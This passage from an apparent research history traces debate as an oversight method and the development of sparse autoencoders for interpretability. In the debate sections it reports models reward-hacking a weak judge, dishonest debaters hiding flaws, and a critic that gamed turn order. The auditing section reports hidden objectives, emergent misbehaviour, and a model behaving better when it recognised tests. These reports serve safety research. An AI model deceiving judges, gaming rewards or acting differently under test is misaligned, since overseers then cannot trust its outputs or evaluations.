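Human feedback and AI feedback both rely on a judge who can recognise a good answer. Most people can compare two summaries of a Reddit post, but few could say which of two proofs, each a thousand pages long, contains a mistake. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), a paper from OpenAI, proposed a game in which two AI systems argue before a human judge. The system that persuades the judge wins, so the second system can earn its reward by exposing a mistake in the first system's answer.

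### How a debate narrows

Both systems see the question and state their answers. They take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and then the judge picks a winner. The game is zero-sum. Debate is a training method, so after training, users need only the opening answer. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, a system trained to win should learn to start with an answer it can defend honestly.

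Irving and colleagues used the example of counting the prime numbers in a huge range. In a smaller version, the question is how many primes there are from 1 to 100. The correct answer is 25, but one debater, Alice, says 26. Under the rules, she has to split the count, and she says there are 15 in the lower half and 11 in the upper half. The upper half has 10, so her opponent, Bob, picks that half. Alice has to split it again, and because her new figures must add up to 11, at least one of them must be wrong too. Bob keeps choosing the part with the extra prime: 76 to 100, then 89 to 100, 95 to 100, 95 to 97, and 95 to 96. After seven splits, Alice has to claim that 95 is prime. Bob wins because the judge can check that 95 is divisible by 5.

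For a billion numbers, the same debate would take about 30 splits. The judge only adds up figures and checks one number. If Alice had said 25 at the start, Bob would have had nothing to dispute.

### The PSPACE result

Irving and colleagues supported the proposal with a theorem from complexity theory, which studies the time and memory needed to solve problems. They replaced the human with a program, H, that answers yes or no in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as its square.

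By itself, H can only settle questions that are easy to compute. If Alice gives it a proposed solution, H can also settle questions whose solutions are easy to check, as with a completed sudoku. If Bob may reply, H can settle whether Alice has a statement that survives every possible reply. A longer debate about a question q asks whether

$$\exists x_0\,\forall x_1\,\exists x_2 \cdots\; H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \dots) = \text{yes}$$

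In words, Alice has an opening statement x₀ such that, whatever Bob replies (x₁), she has a statement x₂, and so on, until H says yes. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, perfect debaters can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. This class includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns. There are far too many possible debates to examine, but one debate between perfect players is enough, much as an amateur can learn which of two Go professionals is stronger by seeing who wins.

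The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and always find the best move, and that the judge never makes a mistake. Real systems have to learn how to debate, and human judges make mistakes. Irving and colleagues called the complexity results "analogies only". *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that research on supervising stronger systems should focus on what debaters can learn.

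### The older computer science

The mathematics behind debate predates its use in AI by decades. In *Alternation* (1981), Ashok Chandra, Dexter Kozen and Larry Stockmeyer at IBM studied an imaginary computer that alternates between checking whether some choice works and whether every choice works. They showed that this machine can solve in polynomial time exactly the problems an ordinary computer can solve with polynomial memory. This is essentially the debate theorem without the AI systems. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) acknowledged that *Alternation* already contained the idea of all-powerful provers persuading a fast verifier.

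In 1985 Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff, and separately László Babai, introduced interactive proofs. A powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a fast verifier, who asks random questions to detect false claims. Adi Shamir later proved that these proofs also cover exactly PSPACE, so in theory a second prover is unnecessary. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) develops such single-prover protocols for checking AI systems. Refereed games, which Uriel Feige and Joe Kilian studied in 1997, are closer to debate because two rival provers send private messages to a judge.

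It is less clear how much of this reached OpenAI directly. The proof in the 2018 paper is two sentences long and relies on a theorem in Michael Sipser's textbook. The episode summary of the Future of Life Institute's podcast *AI Alignment Through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* lists two other inspirations: Christiano's work on amplification, and AlphaGo, which learned Go partly by playing against itself. According to Quanta Magazine, Irving had joined OpenAI in 2017 hoping to work on aligning AI with human goals, and Christiano was already looking for ways to break questions down. The older theory probably didn't give Irving and Christiano the idea so much as confidence in it and a way to describe its reach.

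### Digits and physics questions

The first experiment used pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network that had learned to recognise a digit from a few random bright pixels. Two debaters saw the whole picture, and one had to argue for the correct digit and the other for a wrong digit, which it named at the start. They took turns revealing one pixel at a time to the judge and could not lie about what a pixel showed.

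The judge identified 59.4 percent of the digits from six random pixels, while the honest side won 88.9 percent of debates in which the debaters chose the six pixels. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2 and 85.2 percent. These debates required the liar to commit to one digit. Without that rule, the honest side won only 74.4 percent of six-pixel debates and 59.7 percent of four-pixel ones. The comparison with random pixels somewhat overstates the benefit of debate, since one honest helper would also choose better pixels than random ones. The debaters found their moves by searching through possible games, so the experiment did not test whether systems could learn to debate.

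OpenAI then ran debates over physics questions with human debaters and judges, which Barnes and Christiano described in *Debate update*. Dishonest debaters dodged questions and exploited ambiguous wording, so the researchers changed the rules to stop them. One new rule let a debater question a saved copy of the opponent, which did not know how the debate had continued and so could not adjust its answers to fit.

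In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described a problem with debate that they could not fix, which they called obfuscated arguments. Suppose a dishonest debater gives an argument with 1,000 steps, one of which is wrong, and neither side knows which. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is false but cannot say where the argument fails. If the judge checks a step at random, it will look fine 999 times in 1,000. A long honest argument looks almost the same to the judge, because all of its steps are fine.

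Barnes and Christiano gave a simplified example using RSA-2048, a 617-digit number known to have smaller factors, although nobody has found them. A liar says it has none and splits the argument into two claims, that no prime factor is below some number X and that none is above it. At least one claim must be false, but an opponent who could always identify the false one would be able to factor RSA-2048. Barnes and Christiano thought judges could learn to reject this particular trick. They worried more that they could build similar arguments, with no obvious warning signs, for all the physics questions they had been studying.

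This undermined the most hopeful reading of the PSPACE theorem. Barnes and Christiano concluded that when debaters have limited computing power, a judge can essentially trust only conclusions that the debaters have the resources to verify. Their evidence is mostly worked arguments, so it shows that the trick is possible but not how often it would succeed.

### Debates about a hidden text

At New York University (NYU), Alicia Parrish and colleagues tested debate in 2022 with questions about long reading passages. Human debaters argued for one or two turns, but their arguments did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy. Samuel Bowman, who led much of NYU's work, said in the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* that his agenda had grown out of ideas in the 2018 paper.

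A year later Julian Michael and colleagues, also at NYU, ran longer debates with better debaters. In another talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael recalled hiring "half of the NYU debate team". The debaters could read the story, while the judge saw only what they quoted. The researchers compared debate with "consultancy", in which the judge questions a single expert who argues for one answer, and that answer is wrong half the time. Judges were right 84 percent of the time after debates and 74 percent after consultancies. When GPT-4 replaced the student debaters, debate did not have this advantage.

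In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues, from University College London, Anthropic and elsewhere, got language models to debate well. Human judges who read the debates were 88 percent accurate, compared with a baseline of 60 percent, according to a summary on Cairn Wiki. Making the debaters more persuasive also made judges more accurate, as the 2018 proposal requires. In consultancy, more persuasive consultants made judges less accurate, but Michael pointed out that the AI judge in that comparison believed the consultant about 90 percent of the time.

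NYU researchers trained a better-calibrated judge and then trained a model to debate itself. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), they reported that debate training raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, while training consultants, which argue for an answer without an opponent, did not help.

In all these studies, the debaters knew something that the judge did not. Irving and colleagues had suggested this as a substitute for greater intelligence, because AI systems in 2018 were not more capable than people at most tasks. But quoting from a story the judge can't see is different from explaining a difficult proof, and the results are weaker when the judge and debaters can see the same material.

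### When the judge sees everything

Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind extended the tests to mathematics, code, logic and images in 2024, with weak models judging debates between stronger ones. Debate generally beat consultancy, but when the debaters had no text hidden from the judge, it did not consistently beat asking the judge for the answer directly.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offered an explanation. They tested five pairs of models on programming and logic problems. One model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker judge decided whether the solution was right. In consultancy, where there is no critic, they let the model defend its own answer, because forcing it to argue for an answer it does not believe makes consultancy artificially weak. Debate raised the judge's score, which weighted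 right and wrong solutions equally, by 7 to 16 points on three pairs. It had no measurable effect on the other two, where the critic was no better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge tended to summarise the criticism without checking it.

Five pairs are too few to establish a rule. But the critic's opening statement provided nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable. Most of the value of debate may therefore come from a single good critique, at least when the debaters are not being trained. OpenAI was already training models to write critiques in 2022.

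People may benefit more from debate than weak models do. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, analysed 507 decisions by people about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments. The researchers led about half the judges to start with a mistaken view of the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent after a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, while consultancy made no significant difference. Judges chose between two answers, so random guessing would score 50 percent. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, a drop that could be due to chance.

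### Repairing the theory

Theorists meanwhile tried to account for limits on computing power. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras designed rules under which an honest debater can win using a polynomial amount of computation, even against a dishonest debater with unlimited computing power. They drew on "doubly-efficient" interactive proofs, which Goldwasser and two colleagues had introduced in 2008 so that a weak computer could check work done by a stronger one. This borrowing is the clearest link between debate and the older theory, but the rules cover a fairly limited class of problems.

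In 2025 the same three researchers proposed prover-estimator debate. Alice breaks her claim into smaller claims, and Bob gives a probability for each one without having to choose which to attack. If Alice objects, she must say which probability is wrong, which she cannot do if she has hidden the flaw so well that she cannot find it herself. The method works only if small errors in the probabilities do not change the overall answer.

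Li and colleagues later found simpler rules for the same class of problems. In a version of their example, Alice's claim is true if most of 99 published papers support it, and she says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so at least 17 of her 66 are lies. Bob can pick one of the 66 at random and has about a 26 percent chance of catching her. If she says that only 50 papers support the claim, it could be false with only one lie among them, and Bob's chance can be as low as 2 percent. In that case the rules let him object that her argument is too fragile, and she loses.

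This stops dishonest debaters from hiding one flaw in a long argument, but it also excludes some honest arguments, because a long proof fails if any step is wrong. Li and colleagues proved that no other rules could do fundamentally better on these problems while treating human judgement as a black box, so further progress will need assumptions about how people judge.

Irving became chief scientist of the UK government's AI Security Institute, which has made debate part of its research programme. He worked on prover-estimator debate there with Brown-Cohen and Piliouras, who were at Google DeepMind. In 2025 Marie Buhl and colleagues at the institute sketched a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, for a model trained with debate. Elasky and colleagues note that the sketch assumes debate provides a trustworthy reward and also needs assumptions about obfuscated arguments and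 how training converges. In an early test of the theory, *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models at Harvard to follow the prover-estimator rules and found that the theory's assumptions broke down systematically.

### Training with debate

The 2018 proposal presented debate as a way to train models, but most experiments used models that had not been trained to debate. In 2026, two groups used reinforcement learning to train models on mathematics problems, with one model proposing a solution and another criticising it.

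Wells and colleagues (2026), in a research update on LessWrong, found that the proposer's accuracy rose during debate training. With a weak judge, its final accuracy was between that of a proposer trained without a critic and that of one trained on the true answers. But the critic learned to condemn every solution in emotional language. In longer debates, it first agreed with the proposer and then attacked in the last turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. These results are preliminary because they came from one random seed.

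In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment at Google DeepMind. They trained a research model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class and used the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The trained model played both Alice, who solved the problem, and Bob, who criticised her solution. The judge voted eight times. If Alice won six votes, her reward was 0.75 and Bob's was 0.25. The researchers used the true answers only to measure progress.

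Without Bob, Alice learned to fool the judge. By 60 percent of the way through training, nearly all her solutions included comments that imitated the judge. Her accuracy peaked at 72.6 percent and then fell. With Bob, it peaked at 74.7 percent and largely stayed there. Training on the true answers reached 77.3 percent, so debate closed about 45 percent of the gap between that result and Alice's peak without Bob. The higher peak is a modest gain, but the stability could matter a great deal on tasks without known answers, where nobody would know when to stop training.

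Bob's critiques were less encouraging. In early trials they were long and Bob won almost every time, so the researchers limited them to 150 words. Even then, the critiques used bold text and capital letters and claimed that Alice's work contained a catastrophic flaw. In a post announcing the work, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explained that they keep only Alice's first answer after training, so they mostly do not mind what Bob says as long as it improves Alice's answers. They also acknowledged that the word limit might prevent Bob from explaining a subtle mistake.

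### Does any developer use it?

No AI developer appears to have said publicly that it uses debate to train or oversee a released model. The best evidence comes from Google DeepMind, which has published much of the recent work. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) reported that the company's safety team had helped put monitors and probes (detectors that read a model's internal numbers) into working systems, but under debate it listed only theory and experiments that were still unpublished. Anthropic's experiments with a trained judge, described in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (2023), were also research. Companies disclose so little about training that one could be using debate without saying so.

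The closest thing to an exception is a method that Zhihong Shao and colleagues at DeepSeek used in 2025 to train models on mathematical proofs, in which one model criticises a proof and another criticises the criticism. Li and colleagues call this "debate-like", which seems fair, but the two models do not compete for a judge's verdict.

Someone who traced only the methods in today's products would therefore miss nearly all of this research. They might find the 2018 paper through *Constitutional AI*, which cites it, but they would have no reason to look for obfuscated arguments or alternating computers. They would also miss a useful comparison between debate and human feedback. Irving, Christiano and Amodei worked on both at the same company at about the same time, with the same skills and motive, but only human feedback reached products. In *What just happened?*, Ngo argues that debate and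 similar proposals were immediately separated from the engineering their inventors did.

The most likely reason debate hasn't been used to train released models is that companies had little need for it while people could still judge most of a chatbot's answers directly. The language models of 2018 were also too weak to debate in words. Neither reason is much evidence about the quality of the research, and both are becoming less true. If Google DeepMind trained its next released model with debate, a history traced back from released products would gain about a dozen events, all of them existing research.

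### Coding the events

IBM and NEC, where Kilian worked, are hard to classify. They count as labs here because both have developed AI models, but their researchers were doing theoretical computer science. The UK AI Security Institute counts as academic because it is a public research body. The table omits amplification because it appears in the previous case. It also omits studies that mainly tested existing designs, such as the 2024 Google DeepMind comparison.

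Li and colleagues cited the 1981 and 1997 work in 2026, so their citations are weak evidence that it influenced the original proposal. Their rules have no successor yet and are linked to the training experiment through Brown-Cohen, who worked on both. Labs account for about 6.8 of the 12 events, universities and public institutes for 5.0, and independent researchers for 0.2. Labs account for about 5.3 of the eight events from 2018 onward.

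| Year | Event | Sector | Motive | Link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1981 | Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer: alternation | Lab | Other science | Cited |
| 1985 | Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff; Babai: interactive proofs | Academic | Other science | Shared people |
| 1997 | Feige and Kilian: refereed games | Mixed (1 academic author, 1 lab) | Other science | Cited |
| 2008 | Goldwasser and colleagues: doubly-efficient proofs | Academic | Other science | Attested by participants |
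| 2018 | Irving and colleagues: debate | Lab | Alignment | Cited |
| 2020 | Barnes and Christiano: obfuscated arguments | Lab | Alignment | Cited |
| 2023 | Michael and colleagues: debate against consultancy | Academic | Alignment | Cited |
| 2023 | *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* | Lab | Alignment | Cited |
| 2024 | Khan and colleagues: persuasive AI debaters | Mixed (about 4 academic authors, 4 lab, 2 independent) | Alignment | Cited |
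| 2025 | Brown-Cohen and colleagues: prover-estimator debate | Mixed (2 lab authors, 1 academic) | Alignment | Cited |
| 2026 | Kenton and colleagues: debate in reinforcement learning | Lab | Alignment | Cited |
| 2026 | Li and colleagues: rules against fragile arguments | Mixed (3 academic authors, 1 lab) | Alignment | Shared people |

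## Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders help researchers check a model by examining its activations, the numbers the network computes on the way to an answer. They do not change how the model behaves. RLHF, AI feedback and debate, by contrast, all work on what a model writes.

Reading activations one neuron at a time often works badly, because a neuron (a unit of the network that produces one number) can respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) described a neuron in a small language model at Anthropic that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text, so a high number from it could mean any of the four. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and sparse autoencoders are meant to replace them with units that each have one meaning.

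### Superposition

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition. A language model has to represent far more properties of a text, or features, than a layer has neurons. Under this explanation, each feature has its own direction in the space of activations. A layer with n neurons has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. Using these directions lets a network represent many more features, but it causes some interference, in which one feature's presence makes others look faintly present. Interference does little harm when most features are absent most of the time.

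*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed this happening in networks small enough to understand completely. The researchers, nearly all of them at Anthropic, trained a network to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When all the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, it stored four as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all five as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. The researchers thought it very unclear how much of this would carry over to real networks.

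### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a separate, simpler network. Researchers run the language model over a large amount of text and save the activations from one layer. They then train the autoencoder to rewrite each saved set of activations as a few active features and rebuild the original from them. In the version that Bricken and colleagues used, the encoder, decoder and loss are

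$$f = \text{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d, \qquad \text{loss} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

Here x is the list of activations, f the list of feature strengths and x̂ the reconstruction. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training sets the matrices W_e and W_d and the offsets b_e and b_d, while the researchers choose λ. Each column of W_d is the direction of one feature and has length 1. Without that restriction, training could lower the penalty just by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions to compensate.

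Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents three features. Korean text has direction (1, 0), citations have (−0.5, 0.87), and web requests have (−0.5, −0.87). All three features change the first neuron's activation, so that neuron looks polysemantic on its own. Suppose also that the offsets are zero and that the encoder and decoder both use these directions. When Korean text appears with strength 2, the activations are (2, 0). The encoder measures how far they point along each direction and gets 2, −1 and −1. ReLU sets the negative scores to zero, and the decoder rebuilds (2, 0) exactly from the remaining feature.

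If Korean text and a citation appear together, both with strength 2, the activations are (1, 1.73). Each feature then scores only 1, because the two directions partly cancel, and the reconstruction is half the right size. This interference makes superposition less accurate when features are common.

The last term of the loss favours explanations with few features. Strengths of 3, 1 and 1 would also rebuild (2, 0) exactly, but they would add 5λ to the loss, while Korean text alone adds 2λ. This penalty also makes the autoencoder learn to understate the strength of every feature. With λ at 1, giving Korean text its true strength of 2 results in a loss of 2, while a strength of 1.5 results in an error of 0.25 and a penalty of 1.5, for a loss of 1.75.

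The features come without labels, so researchers read the passages that activate a feature most strongly, or have a language model read them, and then adjust the feature's strength to see how the output changes.

### From the visual cortex to word vectors

The two-part loss comes from neuroscience. In 1996, Olshausen and Field at Cornell University asked in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* why certain cells in the visual cortex respond to edges at a particular place and angle. They suspected that an efficient visual system would describe each scene with a few active elements out of many. They trained 192 patterns to reproduce small patches of ten nature photographs, with a penalty for spreading the activity over many patterns. Most of the patterns turned into short, oriented edges much like the ones the cells respond to. One penalty they tried,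 the sum of absolute values, is the same as the λ term above. They also tested the method on artificial images made from known ingredients, and it recovered them.

Their follow-up, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), focused on codes with more patterns than dimensions, the case that matters for superposition. Neuroscientists call the method sparse coding, and computer scientists call it dictionary learning, where the dictionary is the set of directions. Olshausen and Field had to solve a small optimisation problem for every image to find the strengths. An autoencoder computes them in one step, which is less exact but much faster. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) credits early versions to Adam Coates and Andrew Ng in 2011 and to Alireza Makhzani and Brendan Frey in 2014, who trained them on images.

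Language researchers took up sparse coding in 2015. Programs already represented each word as a list of a few hundred numbers, which people could not interpret. In *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations* (2015), Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon converted lists of 300 numbers into lists of 3,000, of which 91 percent were zero. To test whether people could interpret the new numbers, they showed them four words that scored highly on one number and a fifth that did not, such as "naval, industrial, technological, marine, identity". People found the odd one out 71 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for the original numbers. The sparse lists also did better on standard language tasks, which the researchers considered their most important result.

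In 2016, Sanjeev Arora and colleagues at Princeton used sparse coding to separate the meanings of ambiguous words (*Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*). They expressed the vector for a word such as "apple" as a weighted sum of a fruit direction, a technology direction and several others. Anthropic's researchers later named this work as the earliest reference they knew of to superposition in artificial neural networks.

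*Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (Yun, Chen and colleagues, 2021) then applied sparse coding to a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, a year before the superposition paper. Its four researchers were academics, including Bruno Olshausen, by then at Berkeley, and two of them also worked at Facebook. In BERT, they found a direction for "left" in the sense of departing. In the first layer it responded to every sense of the word, but by the fourth layer its strongest responses were all to the verb. The direction identified the verb about as well as a version of BERT trained to tag parts of speech.

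### From a toy dataset to a language model

"Toy Models of Superposition" (2022) gave researchers a reason to expect sparse coding to find the features a network actually uses. It also connected the method to safety, arguing that if researchers could list every feature in a model, they might be able to show that certain dangerous behaviour could not occur.

Elhage and colleagues suggested building networks without superposition, finding the features afterwards with dictionary learning, or combining the two. Anthropic spent a long time on the first approach before giving it up. Bricken and colleagues illustrated the problem with an example of one neuron and four equally common features, each of which predicts a different next word. The average loss is 0.82 if the neuron fires for only one feature and 0.69 if it fires for two. Training therefore favors a neuron that fires for two features,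 even without superposition.

Sharkey, Braun and Millidge, at the alignment research start-up Conjecture, tested the second option in *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* (December 2022). They made artificial activations from known features, with twice as many features as dimensions, and trained the simplest kind of sparse autoencoder on them. To their slight surprise, it recovered the true features almost completely, as long as λ was in the right range. It still worked when the dictionary was up to eight times too large, which matters because nobody knows how many features a real model has.

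Their results on a small language model were inconclusive. Sharkey later regretted including a tentative estimate of over 100,000 features, which many readers took too seriously. The team published early and without polish so that others could start using the method.

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, applied sparse autoencoders to models with 70 and 410 million parameters. They scored each feature with a procedure from OpenAI. GPT-4 reads passages that activate the feature and writes a description, and a second model uses the description to predict how strongly the feature activates on other passages. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths. In the early layers, the autoencoder's features scored well above single neurons and features found by older statistical methods, but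 the advantage nearly disappeared by the last layer. The autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations also lost information. Substituting it for one layer's activations raised the model's perplexity, a measure of its uncertainty about the next word, from 25 to 40.

Less than a month later, Bricken and colleagues published a much more detailed study of a model with a single layer of 512 neurons, using autoencoders with up to 131,072 features. One feature responded to Arabic script. Arabic made up 0.13 percent of the text but 81 percent of the places where the feature was active, and 98 percent of those where it was strongly active. Removing the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic. No single neuron served the same function. A second model, trained from a different random start, had a nearly identical feature.

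### Descent or parallel discovery?

In 2023, two groups published the same method within weeks of each other, both drawing on an earlier report from Conjecture. Cunningham and colleagues wrote that the report motivated their work, and Sharkey supervised the project. Bricken and colleagues wrote that Anthropic had been exploring sparse autoencoders as only one of several approaches, and they credited the report with their focus on the method. Conjecture's report was itself a response to Anthropic's superposition paper. The two projects were parallel, as Bricken and colleagues said, only in the sense that neither 2023 paper built on the other.

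The groups were also in contact. Trenton Bricken commented on the Conjecture report before it came out and later replicated its toy experiment. Cunningham's team got feedback on a draft from Adam Jermyn, a core contributor to Anthropic's 2023 paper, and Leo Gao, who later led OpenAI's work on sparse autoencoders.

Anthropic credits others less carefully in its publicity than in its research. The information sheet *Unlocking AI understanding* states that the company's team "pioneered the use" of dictionary learning to reveal the inner workings of AI models, which overlooks earlier work by Yun and colleagues and by Conjecture.

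The method would probably have reached Conjecture without the word-vector research or Yun's paper. The Conjecture report mentions neither and cites Olshausen and Field directly. Each paper in the word-vector line does cite earlier ones, though, and both 2023 papers discuss Yun's. Sharkey guessed that the Conjecture report had brought Anthropic's line of research forward by only 0.1 to 4 months.

### Scaling up in 2024

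Cunningham's team could train an autoencoder in under an hour on one graphics processor. They relied mostly on grants and donated computing, including credits from OpenAI. Larger models would need much larger autoencoders. Bricken and colleagues calculated that an autoencoder with 100 features per neuron, for one layer of 10,000 neurons, would have about 20 billion parameters. They pointed out that AI companies were good at this kind of engineering problem.

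In May 2024 Anthropic trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial model. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When the researchers set this feature to a very high value, the model wrote that it was the bridge. Other features responded to flattery, deception and security holes in computer code.

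Google DeepMind and OpenAI both tried to fix the underestimated feature strengths. In April 2024, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind split the encoder in two, so that one part decides whether a feature is present and the other estimates its strength. The penalty applies only to the first part. In June, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI dropped the penalty and kept a fixed number of the strongest features, as Makhzani and Frey had done ten years earlier. They trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations. When they ran GPT-4 on the reconstructed activations, it performed like a model trained with about a tenth of the computation, so the reconstructions still left out a great deal.

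That August, Google DeepMind released more than 400 autoencoders for its open Gemma 2 models. Researchers outside the companies could then study features without paying to train their own autoencoders.

### Attribution graphs

In March 2025 Anthropic's researchers introduced attribution graphs, which trace how a model gets from one feature to the next on a single prompt, something a list of features doesn't show. They used transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but predict a layer's output instead of reproducing its activations. Each active feature is a point in the graph, and the researchers calculate how much it contributed to later features and to the next word.

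In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". They reported that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

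A graph explains only one answer, rather than the model in general. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, wrote that the main reason for studying single prompts had been to avoid "interference weights", which are connections that superposition creates between features as a side effect. Anyone who wants to describe the whole model will have to deal with these weights.

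### Negative results

Researchers also began to compare sparse autoencoders with simpler tools. In February 2025, Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues at MIT and Google DeepMind tested whether the autoencoders' features helped detect known concepts in difficult conditions, such as when data was scarce or mislabelled. The features gave no consistent advantage over baselines such as linear probes, which are simple detectors that learn from labelled examples. In March, Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that probes were better at detecting harmful requests, and moved much of its effort away from sparse autoencoders. The team's finding is strong evidence of the method's limits because the team had invested heavily in it.

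Other results cast doubt on the features themselves. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) reported broadly similar quality scores for trained networks and for networks with random parameters. A good score is therefore poor evidence that the features reflect what a model has learned. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose at EleutherAI trained autoencoders on the same data from different random starts and found that, in one large example, only about 30 percent of the features matched. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that an autoencoder can function well without its features being reproducible.

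The theory has also become more complicated. According to *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026), some meaningful features have a more complex shape than a single direction, although sparse coding can still find structure in them. In 2026, researchers were still asking whether sparse autoencoders beat random baselines (*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*) and whether the usual benchmarks were reliable (*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*).

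Sparse autoencoders are still useful despite these problems, because they can find features that nobody thought to look for. A probe can't do this, as Yun and colleagues pointed out in 2021. Bricken and colleagues, for example, found three features that responded to base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. One responded mainly to letters and another to digits, but the researchers couldn't explain the third until they noticed that its strings decoded into ordinary text. Nobody would have trained a probe for that feature. The 2025 position paper also argues in its title for using sparse autoencoders to discover the unknown, which seems the most convincing reason to keep using them.

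### Use in auditing

Sparse autoencoders are well suited to auditing models for unexpected behaviour. In March 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded, using techniques that included sparse autoencoders. The fourth team, which could only talk to the model, failed. Later that year OpenAI researchers studied a case in which training GPT-4o on bad advice had made it misbehave on unrelated subjects. They compared the model before and after the training and traced much of the change to a feature for a "toxic persona".

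Anthropic has also used the method on models it was about to release. In 2025, its researchers looked for features in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that had grown stronger during post-training, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Some responded to fake or suspicious situations. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model misbehaved somewhat more often in tests, which suggests that part of its good behaviour depended on recognising the tests. In February 2026, Anthropic used both sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs to investigate odd behaviour in Claude Opus 4.6.

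Sparse autoencoders have also been used beyond language. *TRAIL-UKB* (2026) applied one to a model that predicts the course of diseases, but its comparison with simpler baselines had a familiar problem. The sparse autoencoder used about 18 active features at a time and the baselines about 14, so the comparison could not show that the autoencoder was better at equal sparsity.

### Coding the events

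Conjecture is the hardest to classify. It was a company and trained small models, but at the time it was mainly a small research group, so the table lists it as independent. Cunningham's team listed only independent organisations, though one, the Bristol AI Safety Centre, is named after a university city and may have had close ties to the university. The conference version of their paper appeared as Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024), and some later work, including *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026), cites it under Huben's name. A careless citation search could therefore miss the paper or count it twice.

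The table omits Anthropic's 2024 work on Claude 3 Sonnet because it scaled up an existing method, and audits because they apply one. It also omits transcoders, which Jacob Dunefsky, Philippe Chlenski and Neel Nanda described in 2024. Each link is to later work in the same line of research or, in the last row, to Anthropic's audits.

Labs account for about 5.2 of the 12 events, universities for 4.8 and independent researchers for 2. Counting Conjecture as a lab would raise the labs' total to 6.2. Universities account for almost none of the seven events since 2022.

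| Year | Event | Sector | Motive | Link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Olshausen and Field: sparse coding of images | Academic | Other science | Cited |
| 2014 | Makhzani and Frey: keeping only the strongest features | Academic | Capability | Cited |
| 2015 | Faruqui and colleagues: sparse word vectors | Academic | Capability | Cited |
| 2016 | Arora and colleagues: word senses as sums of directions | Academic | Other science | Cited |
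| 2021 | Yun and colleagues: dictionary learning on a transformer | Mixed (3 academic authors, 1 lab) | Other science | Cited |
| 2022 | Elhage and colleagues: superposition in toy models | Mixed (15 lab authors, 1 academic) | Alignment | Cited |
| 2022 | Sharkey and colleagues: sparse autoencoders recover known features | Independent | Alignment | Cited |
| 2023 | Cunningham and colleagues: features in small language models | Independent | Alignment | Cited |
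| 2023 | Bricken and colleagues: features in a one-layer model | Lab | Alignment | Cited |
| 2024 | Rajamanoharan and colleagues: separating presence from strength | Lab | Alignment | Cited |
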